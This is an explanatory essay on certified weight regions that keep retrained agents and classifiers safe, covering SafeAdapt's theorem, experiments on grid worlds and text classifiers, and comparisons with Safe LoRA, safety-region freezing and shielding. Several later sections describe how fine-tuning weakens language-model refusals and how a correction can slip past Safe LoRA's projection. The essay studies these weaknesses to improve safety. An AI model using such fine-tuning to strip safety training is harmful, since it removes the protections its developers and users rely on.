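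The paper proves that every later policy is safe too, by an induction much like the one for moving a box. But the proof requires a large enough K, and nobody knows in advance how large that is. The program starts with K set to the steepest slope measured so far, which the paper acknowledges is optimistic, and raises K when a measurement contradicts it. If g is −0.1 and its gradient is zero, K = 5 allows steps of up to 0.2. If the right value is 20, only steps of up to 0.1 are certain to be safe. A network with ReLU units may have no valid K, because its outputs have kinks.

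In one experiment, Cao and Borrelli trained a controller to imitate a harmful expert. In simulated runs from a grid of starting points, the trained controller kept the system stable wherever the backup controller did. During training, they checked safety only on a 50-by-50 grid of states, so a violation between grid points could go unnoticed. SafeAdapt avoids this problem by requiring a finite list of states. SCPO measures the safety of each proposed step before correcting it, so it needs a simulator or another setting where an unsafe policy does no harm.

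## What the guarantee covers and what it leaves out

SafeAdapt's guarantee takes the form of a theorem, which Anisimov and colleagues prove under four assumptions:

1. The set of states S and the set of actions A are finite.
2. Every safety-critical state has a safe action, so A_safe(s) is never empty for s in S_sc.
3. The source policy passes the surrogate test, so φ̃(s) > M/(1 + M) for every s in S_sc. M is the largest number of safe actions in any critical state.
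4. The deployed agent acts greedily, so in state s it takes argmax_a π_θ(a | s).

Let T be the box around the source weights, and let B be a sound lower bound on the surrogate for every critical state and every policy in T. Theorem 1 then reads:

if B > M/(1 + M), then Φ_sc(π_θ) = 1 for every θ in T

Φ_sc is the share of critical states in which the greedy action is safe. If retraining projects every update onto T, the guarantee holds for the weights θ_t after every step t.

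The box test enforces the second and third assumptions. A critical state without a safe action would have a surrogate of zero, so no box could pass. The source weights are at the centre of the box, so the box can't pass unless those weights pass. The engineer has to ensure that the other two assumptions hold. She also has to supply correct labels, because the theorem defines "safe" by the labelling function U.

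### The proof

Take any policy θ in the box and any critical state s, and let m be the number of safe actions there. Then

φ̃(s; θ) ≥ B > M/(1 + M) ≥ m/(1 + m)

The first inequality holds because B is a lower bound for the whole box, and the last holds because m is at most M and x/(1 + x) increases with x. A surrogate above m/(1 + m) guarantees that the top action is safe. Since θ and s were arbitrary, every policy in the box is safe in every critical state.

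Clipping puts the weights back in the box after each step, so the argument applies to each intermediate policy. Between the optimiser's step and the clip, the weights may lie outside the box. The training loop never runs the policy at that point, but a program that saved the weights then could store an unsafe policy.

### What follows from it

The proof uses no facts about the new task. Every clipped policy would still be safe on the old lake if someone rewarded the agent with 100 points for entering the old holes, reversed the sign of the gradient, or replaced PPO with random noise. The engineer can also stop training at any step, even if the policy hasn't converged.

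The starting state doesn't matter either. For any distribution of starting states on the source task, Anisimov and colleagues derive

E[ U(s, a) ] = 0

where the average runs over the states the greedy agent meets and the actions it takes there. In critical states the theorem makes the action safe, and in all other states there is no unsafe action to take.

### Sampled actions

The PPO agent samples its actions while it learns, and it learns on the new lake, where the certificate doesn't apply. The theorem guarantees only that the greedy version of an intermediate policy would be safe on the old lake.

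If the agent sampled its actions on the old lake, it could fall. With a surrogate just above 0.75 at the ordinary temperature, the chance of an unsafe step is up to 25 percent on each visit to a critical square, and the chance of at least one over four visits can reach 68 percent.

SafeAdapt's settings allow an even higher risk if its temperature T multiplies the logits, as it probably does. At T = 10, a state with three safe actions and one unsafe one can pass when the best safe logit is only 0.11 above the unsafe one and the other two safe actions have almost no probability. An agent that samples without the multiplier would then take the unsafe action about 47 percent of the time in that state.

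An engineer who wants the agent to sample actions could certify a stricter bound, but the box would be smaller. If the surrogate is at least 0.999 throughout the box, at the temperature used for sampling, the risk is at most 0.1 percent per visit.

### The new task

The certificate covers only inputs from the old lake. On the new lake, the agent learns about holes by falling into them, which is harmless in a simulator but expensive with a real robot. Even the finished policy may step into a new hole from a square off its usual route, because the only reward in PPO training is for reaching the goal. To check for this, the engineer would have to label the new lake's squares and test the finished policy on each.

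### Wrong or missing labels

Suppose the engineer's map of the standard lake omits the hole on square 12. Squares 8 and 13 border no other hole, so they drop off the list of critical states. SafeAdapt can then certify a safety rate of 1 on the remaining six squares even if the agent steps down from square 8 into the hole, because the proof is valid only for the lake as mapped.

A program computes the labels from a rule, so one mistake in the rule can affect many states at once. A rule that checks only one move ahead can also label an action safe when it makes a later fall unavoidable.

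A faulty sensor has a similar effect. If the agent stands on square 9 but its sensor reports square 8, the policy may choose "up", which is safe on 8 but leads into a hole from 9.

### States that nobody can list

A robot's position is a pair of real numbers, so no program can check every state separately. Checking a grid of positions isn't enough. Suppose the robot's state is a single number x, and the unsafe action's logit exceeds the best safe one by

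1 − 100·|x − 0.05|

Two ReLU units can produce this function. The unsafe action is behind by 4 at x = 0 and x = 0.1, so a test at steps of 0.1 misses the interval between 0.04 and 0.06, where the robot takes the unsafe action.

In principle, one could divide the range of states into cells and use IBP with intervals for both the state and the weights. Each cell would need an action that is safe everywhere in it. Dividing each of six measurements into ten intervals makes a million cells, and the added uncertainty about the state loosens the bounds. SafeAdapt doesn't attempt this, and Anisimov and colleagues leave continuous states to future work.

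A finite set can be just as impractical. A grey image of 84 by 84 pixels with 256 shades has about 10^16,992 possible values.

### Rounding error

The proof treats weights and logits as real numbers, but computers round them. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) shows that a correct bound on the real-number network may not hold for the network that actually runs. The rounded result depends on the precision and on the order of additions, which can change with the hardware or the number of inputs processed together. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, computed from left to right, gives 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision.

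For an agent, rounding is dangerous when a safe and an unsafe action have nearly equal logits. If the safe action's logit is 10.0000003 and the unsafe action's is 10, both round to 10 in single precision, because single-precision numbers near 10 are about 0.000001 apart. A program that breaks ties by taking the first action in its list may then take the unsafe one.

Rounding can also push a weight out of its box. If the upper limit is 0.1 in double precision, storing the clipped weight in single precision makes it about 0.1000000015.

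Rounding each limit inwards prevents the second problem. For the first, Szász and colleagues conclude that interval bounds cover the running network if they follow its exact order of operations, precision and rounding, and these never vary. A less exact precaution is to require a lead, say 0.001 for a small network with moderate weights, that is far larger than the likely rounding error. A strict proof would still need a bound on that error.

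### A trainer who leaves out the clipping

The certificate describes a region of weights but doesn't stop anyone from moving the weights outside it. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues suggest that the publisher of a language model could let customers fine-tune it while guaranteeing that it keeps its aligned behaviour. To do this, the publisher must run the training or inspect the result. The inspection is simple, since it only requires comparing each weight with its two limits and needs no data from the old task. But a customer who runs the model on her own computer can skip both the clipping and the inspection.

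The guarantee also requires the rest of the system to stay unchanged. In the experiments with text classifiers, the box covers one layer, which receives its inputs from a frozen foundation model. If the provider replaces that model, the certificate no longer applies, even if every weight in the layer stays inside its interval. Compressing the weights can also invalidate the certificate. Rounding to a format with steps of 0.02 can move a weight by up to 0.01, which may push it outside a narrow interval, so the inspection should come after compression.

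### A box without a good policy

Anisimov and colleagues state that the theorem doesn't guarantee that the box contains a policy that reaches either the old goal or the new one. Sometimes the two tasks conflict. Suppose the network's input doesn't show which lake the agent is on, and the new lake has a single hole, on square 14. The goal on square 15 borders only squares 11 and 14, so the agent must cross 11, which was a hole on the old lake. The old rule forbids every step onto 11, so no policy that obeys it can reach the new goal.

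A marker removes this conflict, but the box may still be too small. In the example network from the earlier sections, the safe logit leads by at least 0.29 throughout the largest box that endpoint arithmetic can certify. Suppose a marker adds c to the unsafe logit on the new task only, where that action is now correct. The agent takes the action only if c exceeds the safe logit's lead, so the box must allow values of c above 0.29. The old task puts no limit on c, but if the search stops when the interval for c reaches only 0.2, the retrained agent never takes the correct action.

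### Error rates estimated from samples

Nobody can list every text that a hate-speech classifier might receive, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues estimate its expected error from N samples and add a correction in case those samples are unusually easy.

To derive the correction, let X₁ to X_N be independent errors between 0 and 1, with true mean μ and sample mean X̄. For any s > 0, Markov's inequality and independence give

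Pr(μ − X̄ ≥ ε) ≤ e^(−sNε) · ( E[ e^(s(μ − X₁)) ] )^N ≤ e^(−sNε + Ns²/8)

The second step is Hoeffding's lemma, which limits the expectation for any quantity confined to an interval of length 1. The right side is smallest at s = 4ε, where it equals e^(−2Nε²). Setting this equal to β, the accepted chance of being wrong, gives

ε = √( ln(1/β) / (2N) )

For 95 percent confidence, β is 0.05 and ln(1/β) is about 3. The last column gives the highest measured error that still certifies a true error of at most 5 percent:

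| Samples | Correction ε | Highest measured error |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.087 | none |
| 1,000 | 0.039 | 0.011 |
| 10,000 | 0.012 | 0.038 |
| 100,000 | 0.004 | 0.046 |

Halving the correction takes four times as many samples. The first row matters because Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues draw 200 examples per old task when they recompute a box from stored data. A guarantee for several tasks also needs a smaller β for each task. If each of five bounds holds with 95 percent probability, the chance that all five hold is only guaranteed to be at least 75 percent.

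The paper also gives a correction based on Chebyshev's inequality, √(σ²/(Nβ)), where σ² is the variance of the errors. With the largest possible variance, 1/4, the correction is 0.071 for 1,000 samples. For a classifier known to be wrong 1 percent of the time, it would be only 0.014, which is smaller than Hoeffding's, but the engineer would have to know the variance. If the loss has no upper limit, the paper caps it at a fixed maximum, so the guarantee applies to the capped loss.

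### One correction for the whole box

Hoeffding's bound holds for a policy chosen before anyone looks at the samples. Retraining could produce any of the infinitely many policies in the box, and applying the correction to each one separately would give infinitely many chances to be wrong.

The worst-case bound avoids this. For each example, IBP computes a number g(x, y) that is at least as large as the error of every policy in the box:

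φ(θ, x, y) ≤ g(x, y) for every θ in T

This number depends on the box and the example, and not on the policy that retraining will choose. If the box is fixed before the samples are drawn, the values of g are independent and lie between 0 and 1, so one application of Hoeffding's bound gives

E[ φ(θ, x, y) ] ≤ E[ g(x, y) ] ≤ (average of g over the samples) + ε

The first inequality always holds for all policies at once, and the second fails with probability at most β. If the average of g over 1,000 samples is 0.06, then with 95 percent confidence every policy in the box has a true error of at most 0.099. The bound may be loose, because g uses the worst policy for each example separately.

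### Why the certificate needs fresh data

Suppose a classifier has memorised its 1,000 training images but gets 10 percent of new images wrong. For a narrow enough box around its weights, the worst-case error on the training images is zero. Adding the correction would wrongly certify a true error of at most 3.9 percent, although the source network at the centre of the box has an error of 10 percent. The calculation fails because the network was fitted to these images, so its errors on them aren't representative of its errors on new images.

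The box search causes the same problem. It widens intervals until the worst-case error on its examples reaches the limit, so the size of the resulting box may depend on peculiarities of those examples. A sound procedure therefore needs data that neither the training nor the search has used.

The paper's text specifies data held out during training, but its Algorithm 1 trains the network on a dataset D₁ and then passes the same D₁ to the box computation. The pseudocode may omit a split that the experiments made. If the experiments followed the pseudocode literally, their certificates bound the error on the training examples, and the Hoeffding correction can't extend those bounds to new examples.

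A smaller complication is that Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues save up to 100 boxes and choose among them during retraining, but their formula has no term for the number of boxes. If all 100 are tested on the same fresh samples, the engineer should divide β by 100, which raises the correction for 1,000 samples from 0.039 to 0.062.

The samples must also come from the distribution the classifier will face. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues note that this rules out selecting samples by a heuristic, such as keeping only typical cases. The guarantee would also no longer hold if people changed how they write hate speech, because the old samples would not represent new posts.

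### Why a sample cannot prove that failure never happens

Policies in the box can still make mistakes even if a test finds none. Suppose no policy in the box misclassifies any of 1,000 fresh examples. If the true average of the worst-case error g were 0.3 percent, this result would still occur about 5 percent of the time, since 0.997^1000 ≈ 0.05. At 95 percent confidence, the test therefore can't rule out an error rate just under 0.3 percent. At that rate, a service that checks a million posts a day could misclassify almost 3,000 of them.

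More samples lower this figure but never bring it to zero, so a sampled certificate can bound a policy's failure rate but can't show that the rate is zero.

Sampling has another weakness for agents, because retraining can change which states they encounter. SafeAdapt therefore checks the whole list of critical states. *SPoRt* (2025) also addresses new policies in reinforcement learning, but its guarantee bounds the probability that a new policy violates a safety property.

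## Results from grid worlds to language models

The safety theorem already establishes how safely SafeAdapt's agents act on the old task, so the experiments are mainly useful for testing whether an agent can still learn a new task when its weights must stay in the box.

Anisimov and colleagues tested this in two grid worlds, Frozen Lake and Poisoned Apple. In each, they compared the source policy with three retrained versions: ordinary PPO, PPO with an EWC penalty, and SafeAdapt. The networks were small, with two hidden layers of 64 units for Frozen Lake and 256 for Poisoned Apple. They trained every policy with ten random seeds.

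### The standard lake

On the four-by-four lake, retraining could last up to 50,000 steps, but it ended early if a check found that the agent reached the new goal. The results were:

| Policy | Critical squares handled safely (old lake) | Runs without a fall (old lake) | Old goal reached | New goal reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source policy | 1.00 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Ordinary PPO | 0.88 | 10% | 0% | 100% |
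| PPO with EWC | 0.94 | 60% | 30% | 100% |
| SafeAdapt | 1.00 | 100% | 90% | 100% |

The 0.88 figure has a standard deviation of zero, which is consistent with seven of the eight squares being safe in every run. One wrong square was therefore enough to send nine of the ten agents into a hole. The tenth agent presumably had a wrong square too, but avoided it and never reached the old goal either.

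EWC averaged 0.94, with a standard deviation of 0.06. Five flawless runs and five with one wrong square would give these numbers. Six agents stayed out of the holes, but only three of them reached the old goal.

SafeAdapt learned the new lake as reliably as the other methods. It also kept most of its skill on the old lake, although the certificate doesn't guarantee this. Nine of the ten agents still reached the old goal, and the tenth stayed safe but didn't reach it.

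### What the lake marker contributes

The lake marker in the Frozen Lake input makes retraining easier. If the marker is 0 on the old lake and 1 on the new one, the network multiplies all 64 marker weights by zero on the old lake, so the safety test does not limit them.

This lets training activate idle units on the new lake. Suppose a ReLU unit receives −1 on every old square, so its output there is zero. If training raises its marker weight from 0 to 3, the unit outputs 2 on the new lake and still outputs zero on the old one. Its outgoing weights can then change the logits on the new lake without affecting those on the old lake, as long as the unit stays off on the old lake throughout the box.

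Anisimov and colleagues describe Poisoned Apple as the harder setting because it has no marker. But its input lists the contents of every cell, so the network can recognise the task from the positions of the apples. Neither world seems to include the hardest case, where the new task rewards an action that the old rule forbids for the same input.

### Poisoned Apple

In this world, an agent on a five-by-five grid earns 1 for each safe apple and loses 1 for each poisoned one. The run continues after a poisoned apple and ends when the agent has collected all the safe ones.

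| Policy | Critical states handled safely (old grid) | Runs without a poisoned apple (old grid) | Reward on old grid | Reward on new grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source policy | 1.00 | 100% | 1.96 | −0.04 |
| Ordinary PPO | 0.93 | 100% | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| PPO with EWC | 0.93 | 100% | 1.02 | 0.86 |
| SafeAdapt | 1.00 | 100% | 0.91 | 0.96 |

No agent ate a poisoned apple on the old grid, so SafeAdapt prevented no accidents here. The methods differed only in critical states outside the agents' routes. Those states would matter if an agent started somewhere else, or if further training changed its route.

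The rewards seem to include a small penalty for each step, so 1.96 probably means two apples and 0.91 means one. If so, SafeAdapt's agents lost as much of their old skill as the unconstrained agents did.

The EWC averages are consistent with nine agents behaving like the unconstrained ones and the tenth still behaving like the source policy. Nine rewards of 0.96 and one of −0.04 average 0.86, and nine of 0.91 and one of 1.96 average 1.02. The penalty seems to have prevented one agent from learning the new task, without improving the average safety of the critical states.

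Anisimov and colleagues also report a 100 percent success rate on the new grid for every policy, including the source policy, whose reward was −0.04. That policy probably collected a poisoned apple as well as the safe one. Success apparently requires only collecting the safe apples, so the reward is the better measure.

### Larger lakes

To see how the method scales, Anisimov and colleagues tested it on a second set of lakes, with "diagonal" layouts of three sizes. They kept the same network and training settings throughout.

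| Lake | Policy | Critical squares handled safely (old lake) | Runs without a fall (old lake) | Old goal reached | New goal reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | Ordinary PPO | 0.53 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 4×4 | PPO with EWC | 0.67 | 30% | 30% | 100% |
| 4×4 | SafeAdapt | 1.00 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 6×6 | Ordinary PPO | 0.52 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 6×6 | PPO with EWC | 0.74 | 10% | 0% | 100% |
| 6×6 | SafeAdapt | 1.00 | 100% | 80% | 100% |
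| 8×8 | Ordinary PPO | 0.49 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 8×8 | PPO with EWC | 0.79 | 12% | 0% | 100% |
| 8×8 | SafeAdapt | 1.00 | 100% | 88% | 88% |

With EWC, the share of safe squares rises with the size of the lake, but agents fall more often on the two larger lakes than on the smallest. One likely reason is that a longer route crosses more critical squares. If each square were safe with probability 0.79, independently of the others, a route crossing nine would be safe only 12 percent of the time.

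The 8×8 results don't fit the stated ten seeds. Each run either reaches the goal or doesn't, so ten runs could average 0.8 or 0.9 but not 0.88. Seven successes in eight runs would give a mean of 0.875 and a standard deviation of 0.33, which matches the reported 0.88 ± 0.33. EWC's 0.12 ± 0.33 likewise fits one safe run in eight.

Anisimov and colleagues don't explain the two missing runs. SafeAdapt failed to learn the new lake in one of eight attempts if the computer didn't finish those runs, but in three of ten if the program stopped because it couldn't find a usable box.

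They suggest that larger lakes may need larger networks. A larger network would give the policy more capacity, but interval bounds become looser as a network gets wider or deeper. It isn't clear which effect would matter more.

### How strong the comparison with EWC is

The published settings list one EWC strength, λ = 5,000, for both worlds. Every EWC agent solved the new task on Frozen Lake, so a stronger penalty might have preserved more safety without preventing adaptation. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues set λ to a million in their experiments, although the two values aren't directly comparable because the training losses differ.

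SafeAdapt also had more information than EWC, which did not use the list of critical states and their safe actions. A fairer baseline would keep training the policy on those safe actions during retraining. It would not come with a proof that the policy stays safe, but it might forget much less than EWC did.

The sample is also small. EWC was safe in six of ten runs on the standard lake, so its true rate of safe runs could plausibly be anywhere from about 26 to 88 percent. No independent replication or extension of SafeAdapt seems to have appeared between April and October 2026.

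### Digits and photographs

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested certified boxes on classifiers that learn a sequence of tasks. They split the ten MNIST digits at random into five pairs, each with one odd and one even digit, and trained a small convolutional network on one pair after another. They posed the problem in three ways:

- **Task-incremental:** the network knows which pair an image comes from and only has to choose between two digits.
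- **Domain-incremental:** the network has to answer "odd" or "even" without knowing the pair.
- **Class-incremental:** the network has to choose among all the digits it has learned so far, without knowing the pair.

Across 100 runs of the task-incremental version, all the continual-learning methods did well. In the other two versions, accuracy fell as the tasks accumulated. Certified boxes gave average accuracy similar to EWC and the other baselines, and in the domain-incremental version the network kept higher accuracy on the first pair. InterContiNet's boxes, by contrast, often shrank until they left little room to learn.

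Each box also comes with a guaranteed minimum accuracy on the earlier tasks. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues report most of these minimums as lines in charts, without exact values. They should be compared with random guessing, which is right half the time in the domain-incremental version, so a guaranteed accuracy of 55 percent there would be valid but not very useful.

Storing old examples helped considerably. With 15,000 stored images, the method beat A-GEM, a baseline that replays old examples, in the class-incremental version. But the goals were modest, since the program stopped recomputing the box once the network reached 65 percent accuracy on the new digits.

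For photographs, the researchers used CIFAR-10 and a ResNet18, an 18-layer convolutional network. They trained the whole network on the first task, then retrained and certified only the final part.

The main text and the appendix describe this experiment differently. In the main text, the ten classes form five random pairs and the certified part is a single linear layer. In the appendix, the researchers choose four pairs by hand, such as cat and truck, and certify a small multilayer network. The appendix is probably right about the pairs in the domain-incremental version, where the network has to tell animals from vehicles. Each pair there needs one animal and one vehicle, and CIFAR-10 has six kinds of animal and four kinds of vehicle, so five pairs are impossible.

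The type of layer matters for the certificates because interval bounds on the logits are exact for a linear layer but usually loose for a multilayer network. If the certified part was linear, the results are weak evidence of how well the bounds work in deeper networks.

In the domain-incremental version, certified boxes gave higher accuracy than any baseline. Their guaranteed minimum accuracy was lower than the accuracy the baselines achieved. This is normal, because the guarantee has to cover the worst network in the box. All methods did badly in the class-incremental version, and certified boxes had a clear advantage only in remembering the first task.

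### Hate speech and sentiment

The experiments closest to language models use text classifiers. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, and a linear layer uses those numbers to classify the text as hateful or not. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues froze the embedding model and trained the linear layer on Jigsaw, a collection of labelled online comments. They then computed certified boxes for the linear layer and retrained it within those boxes on one of five other collections, including tweets and messages that use emoji.

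The researchers repeated this with embedding models from five companies. Retraining inside the box sometimes slightly reduced accuracy on the new collection, but each classifier kept what they describe as a non-trivial guaranteed minimum accuracy on the Jigsaw comments.

A second experiment started with a classifier that labels English texts as negative, neutral or positive, and retrained it on other languages. With embeddings from Google, Voyage and OpenAI, the results were close to those of an EWC baseline and occasionally better.

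These baselines make the comparison hard to interpret. In the hate-speech charts, one reference line is for a classifier that uses M2-BERT embeddings, and the sentiment charts use a single line for Voyage-3. A certified classifier with a different embedding model may beat the line because its embeddings are better. The paper also describes the M2-BERT baseline as trained with EWC in one place and as unconstrained in another.

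Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues present these results as the first evidence that formal guarantees of this kind can work in applications built on language models. That description fits the classifiers, but the certified part is tiny. If an embedding has 3,000 numbers, a linear layer with two outputs has about 6,000 weights, roughly as many as the Frozen Lake policy. The guarantee covers how well the layer classifies comments and doesn't limit what a language model writes.

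### Why a whole language model is much harder

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues argue that their method applies in principle to models of any size, but loose interval bounds are a serious obstacle in practice.

By a rough calculation, if each layer has 4,096 inputs and weights with an average size of 0.01, the interval for a unit's value grows about 41-fold per layer, or by a factor of about 10¹⁶ over ten layers. Language models rescale their values between layers, which limits how large the values get. But bounding the rescaling requires dividing one uncertain quantity by another, and this loosens the bounds further.

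Attention, the mechanism that sets how much a language model draws on each earlier word, causes a similar problem. If two words have equal attention scores, and each score could be up to 3 higher or lower, the first word's share of attention could be anything from 0.2 to 99.8 percent. The bounds on the next layer must cover both extremes, even if no network in the box produces either.

The usual interval method also assumes that activation functions never decrease. GELU, a common choice in language models, decreases slightly before it rises. Such a function still has valid bounds, but computing them requires a different rule from the one for ReLU.

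Even with perfect bounds, we would still have to define safety. For a language model, the state is the text so far, and the action is the next token, which is a word or part of one. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts of 20 tokens, a finite number but far too many to list.

Most tokens also can't be labeled safe or unsafe, because the label depends on text that the model hasn't written yet. "Sure" may begin a cake recipe or instructions for a weapon. And if only one of the 100,000 tokens were unsafe in some state, SafeAdapt's test would require the safe tokens to have a total probability above 0.99999.

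An engineer could write a narrower rule that lists 1,000 harmful requests and requires every model in the box to begin its answer to each with the same ten-token refusal. This gives 10,000 states with one safe action each and a threshold of only 0.5. But the certificate wouldn't cover reworded requests.

### Safe LoRA

Other researchers restrict how a whole language model's weights may change, but they don't prove that this keeps the model safe. They restrict the changes because fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the new training data are harmless. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) discusses several earlier studies of this problem.

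Many developers fine-tune with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small correction. A weight matrix W becomes W + BA, where B and A are much thinner matrices. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million weights, while B and A at rank 8 together hold 65,536.

*Safe LoRA* (Hsu, Lin and Yu, 2024) was an early attempt to make fine-tuning safer. It compares a model's weights before and after alignment training, which teaches the model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and treats the difference as the directions that matter for safety. After fine-tuning, it projects a layer's correction onto those directions if the correction and its projection are too dissimilar.

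In two dimensions, suppose alignment training moved the weights along (1, 0), and fine-tuning produces the correction (0.6, 0.8). The projection is (0.6, 0), and the cosine similarity between the correction and its projection is 0.6. The program would replace the correction with its projection if the threshold were 0.7, but would leave it unchanged if the threshold were 0.5.

The method needs no data or further training. Hsu and colleagues report that, with it, a model fine-tuned only on malicious examples stayed about as safe as the original. When the training data mixed malicious and harmless examples, the method reduced the damage and preserved performance on the new task.

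However, there is no proof that the directions used for the projection are safe. Any such set of directions also includes their opposites. In the example, the correction (−1, 0) would completely undo the alignment training, but the projection would leave it unchanged, so the program would accept it. Such corrections may be rare in fine-tuning, but the method doesn't rule them out.

Ponkshe and colleagues found in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Distinct* (2025) that the directions in which alignment training moves the weights amplify useful behaviour as much as safe behaviour. They found no clear evidence of directions that control safety alone, so alignment training may not have directions of its own.

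### Do language models have safety regions?

Another approach is to find the weights that make a model refuse harmful requests and freeze them during fine-tuning. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) tests four ways of finding these "safety regions". Here a "region" is a selection of weights, whereas a certified region is a set of permitted values for all the weights.

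They reasoned that if a model has a real safety region, a method should find the same one whichever harmful requests it uses for the search. They gave each method ten sets of requests and measured the overlap as

IoU = (number of weights in all ten regions) / (number of weights in at least one region)

An IoU of 1 means that the ten regions are identical. Since some weights also serve ordinary language use, they repeated the measurement after removing those that the same method rated important for harmless requests. The ranges below cover several open models, mostly with 7 or 8 billion weights:

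| Method | What it selects | Overlap of ten regions | Overlap without general-use weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | single weights | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda | single weights | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| SafeNeuron | rows or columns of weights | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| NLSR | weights in a LoRA correction | 0.01–0.45 | 0.001–0.09 |

These overlaps are low for a supposedly fixed part of the model, but most are far above chance. Ten random selections of 1 percent of the weights would have almost nothing in common. An IoU of 0.29 means that at least 29 percent of every region appears in all ten. The methods therefore find some weights consistently, but much of each region depends on the requests used to find it.

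The order in which request sets are added could mislead a researcher into thinking the regions had converged. Li and colleagues added ten sets one by one to the SafeNeuron test, nine of them from the same source. When one of those nine came last, it reduced the overlap by only 3.3 percent. When the set from the other source came last, it reduced the overlap by 23.7 percent.

The fourth method, SafeLayer, selects whole layers in the middle of the model. Its first stage gave consistent results, but Li and colleagues couldn't reproduce the second, which is supposed to determine exactly which layers matter.

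Earlier studies also disagree about whether freezing works. The SafeLayer and SafeNeuron papers reported that freezing the regions they identified preserved safety during fine-tuning. Wei and colleagues, who applied SNIP and Wanda to safety in 2024, found that freezing did not stop fine-tuning attacks. Li and colleagues suggest that other parts of the network may take over the function of the frozen ones.

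The small network from the earlier sections shows another way freezing can fail. Its safe logit is p·v and its unsafe logit is q·v, with p = 2 and q = 1. If an engineer freezes p and v because they produce the safe action, training can still raise q to 3, which makes the unsafe action win. A certified box limits q as well as p and v.

Li and colleagues present their findings as a test of consistency and don't claim to refute the safety gains that others have reported. They studied only overlap, using mostly English data and models of moderate size. They did not test whether regions with low overlap protect a model less well.

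### More recent methods

Researchers have continued to develop uncertified restrictions. *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* (2026) trains only the top 1 percent of safety-critical weights, rather than freezing them, to make an unaligned model safer. The method still has to find the right weights, so the doubts about stable regions apply to it too.

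Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAME*, studied model editing, which changes individual facts a model has learned. They observed that a series of edits can make a model less safe even when the new facts are harmless. Their method estimates a direction in the model's internal activations associated with safety and uses it to constrain each weight change. On three open models with 4 to 14 billion weights, it reduced unsafe answers to malicious requests, and the edits still worked.

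Many methods now exist for preserving safety during fine-tuning. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (October 2026) cites at least six, including SaLoRA, AsFT and Safe Delta.

### Small changes with large effects

A simpler precaution would be to keep all the weight changes small. Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, in *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, prove that this is not enough. They consider a model fine-tuned by gradient descent on a few examples, with a squared-error loss and weights that stay close to their starting values. Under some smoothness conditions, the average squared change in the model's outputs on other inputs is at least

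c · (γ r / σ)²

Here r is the total size of the errors that fine-tuning has to correct, and c is a constant. The number σ measures how strongly the outputs on the new examples can respond to a change in the weights. The number γ measures the minimum response of the outputs on the other inputs when the weights change in the directions needed to fit the new examples.

A linear model with two weights shows why the size of the change doesn't help. Its output is the sum of each input times its weight. Suppose the output for the new example (100, 0) has to rise by 1. Gradient descent raises the first weight by 0.01 and leaves the second unchanged. The output for an old input of (80, 60) then rises by 0.8. In the formula, r = 1, σ = 100 and γ = 80, so (γ r / σ)² = 0.64, which is the square of 0.8.

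The theorem weakens as the number of examples grows, and Awasthi and colleagues tested it only on linear and simple non-linear models. It therefore doesn't show how much a large language model will change after ordinary fine-tuning.

A certified box avoids this particular problem because it takes the old inputs into account. If the old output may change by at most 0.1, the first weight can move by at most 0.00125 within the box. The output for the new example can then rise by only 0.125 instead of 1, so the old behaviour is safe but the model hardly learns.

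A better solution exists outside the box. If the first weight rises by 0.01 and the second falls by about 0.0133, the new output rises by the full 1 and the old output doesn't change. No certified box can contain both this solution and the starting weights, because a box lets each weight move independently.

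## Compared with checking afterwards and with shielding at run time

An engineer has an agent that crosses the standard four-by-four lake safely. She wants to retrain it for a new lake without losing its safety on the old one. Whichever approach she takes, she starts from the list of the eight critical squares and their safe actions.

With a certified box, she does most of the work before retraining. She trains the source policy until it passes on the list, searches for a box, certifies it, and then clips the weights after every retraining step. If the search finds only a tiny box, she knows before retraining starts. If the box is too small for the new lake, training stalls, and the agent is safe but can't do the new task. She has to trust the labels, the program that computes the bounds, and the clipping.

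She could instead retrain without restrictions and check the result. The check runs the network once for each of the eight squares and compares its top action with the list. If any square fails, she has used up the whole training budget on an agent she can't deploy. She has to trust the labels and the checking program, but not the training code, because bugs there don't make the verdict less reliable.

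With a shield, she retrains the agent without restrictions and then runs it. Whenever its top action on the old lake is unsafe, the shield replaces it with the safe action that has the highest logit. The project can go ahead whatever the retraining produces, but the shield has to work at every step for as long as the agent is in use.

On a lake this small, the two alternatives are hard to improve on. Checking afterwards takes eight runs of a small network, which take almost no time and give an exact answer. The shield needs no more information than the box does. Anisimov and colleagues say that shielding requires an abstract model of the environment, while SafeAdapt requires only a labelling function. But they also assume that every critical state has a safe action, and under that assumption the labels are enough to build this simple shield. It gives the same guarantee as their theorem and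 doesn't restrict the weights.

The box is more attractive when retraining takes a lot of compute, when the old task is hard to test again, or when nobody can be sure that a shield will always be running.

### Retraining until the check passes

In SafeAdapt's Frozen Lake experiment, this check would apparently have rejected all ten agents retrained with ordinary PPO, including the one that never fell. About half of the agents retrained with EWC would have passed. At that rate, an engineer who repeats the EWC retraining with new random seeds would need about two attempts on average, and the resulting agent would be as safe on the eight squares as one from a certified box. Anisimov and colleagues did not test this strategy, which is probably the strongest alternative to theirs in a small grid world.

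If a model takes weeks to train, each failed attempt wastes weeks, and any number of attempts may fail. The engineer can waste less time by checking saved versions during training, or by training the rejected agent further on the squares it got wrong. But correcting the agent on one square can cause an error on another, so she has to check the whole list again.

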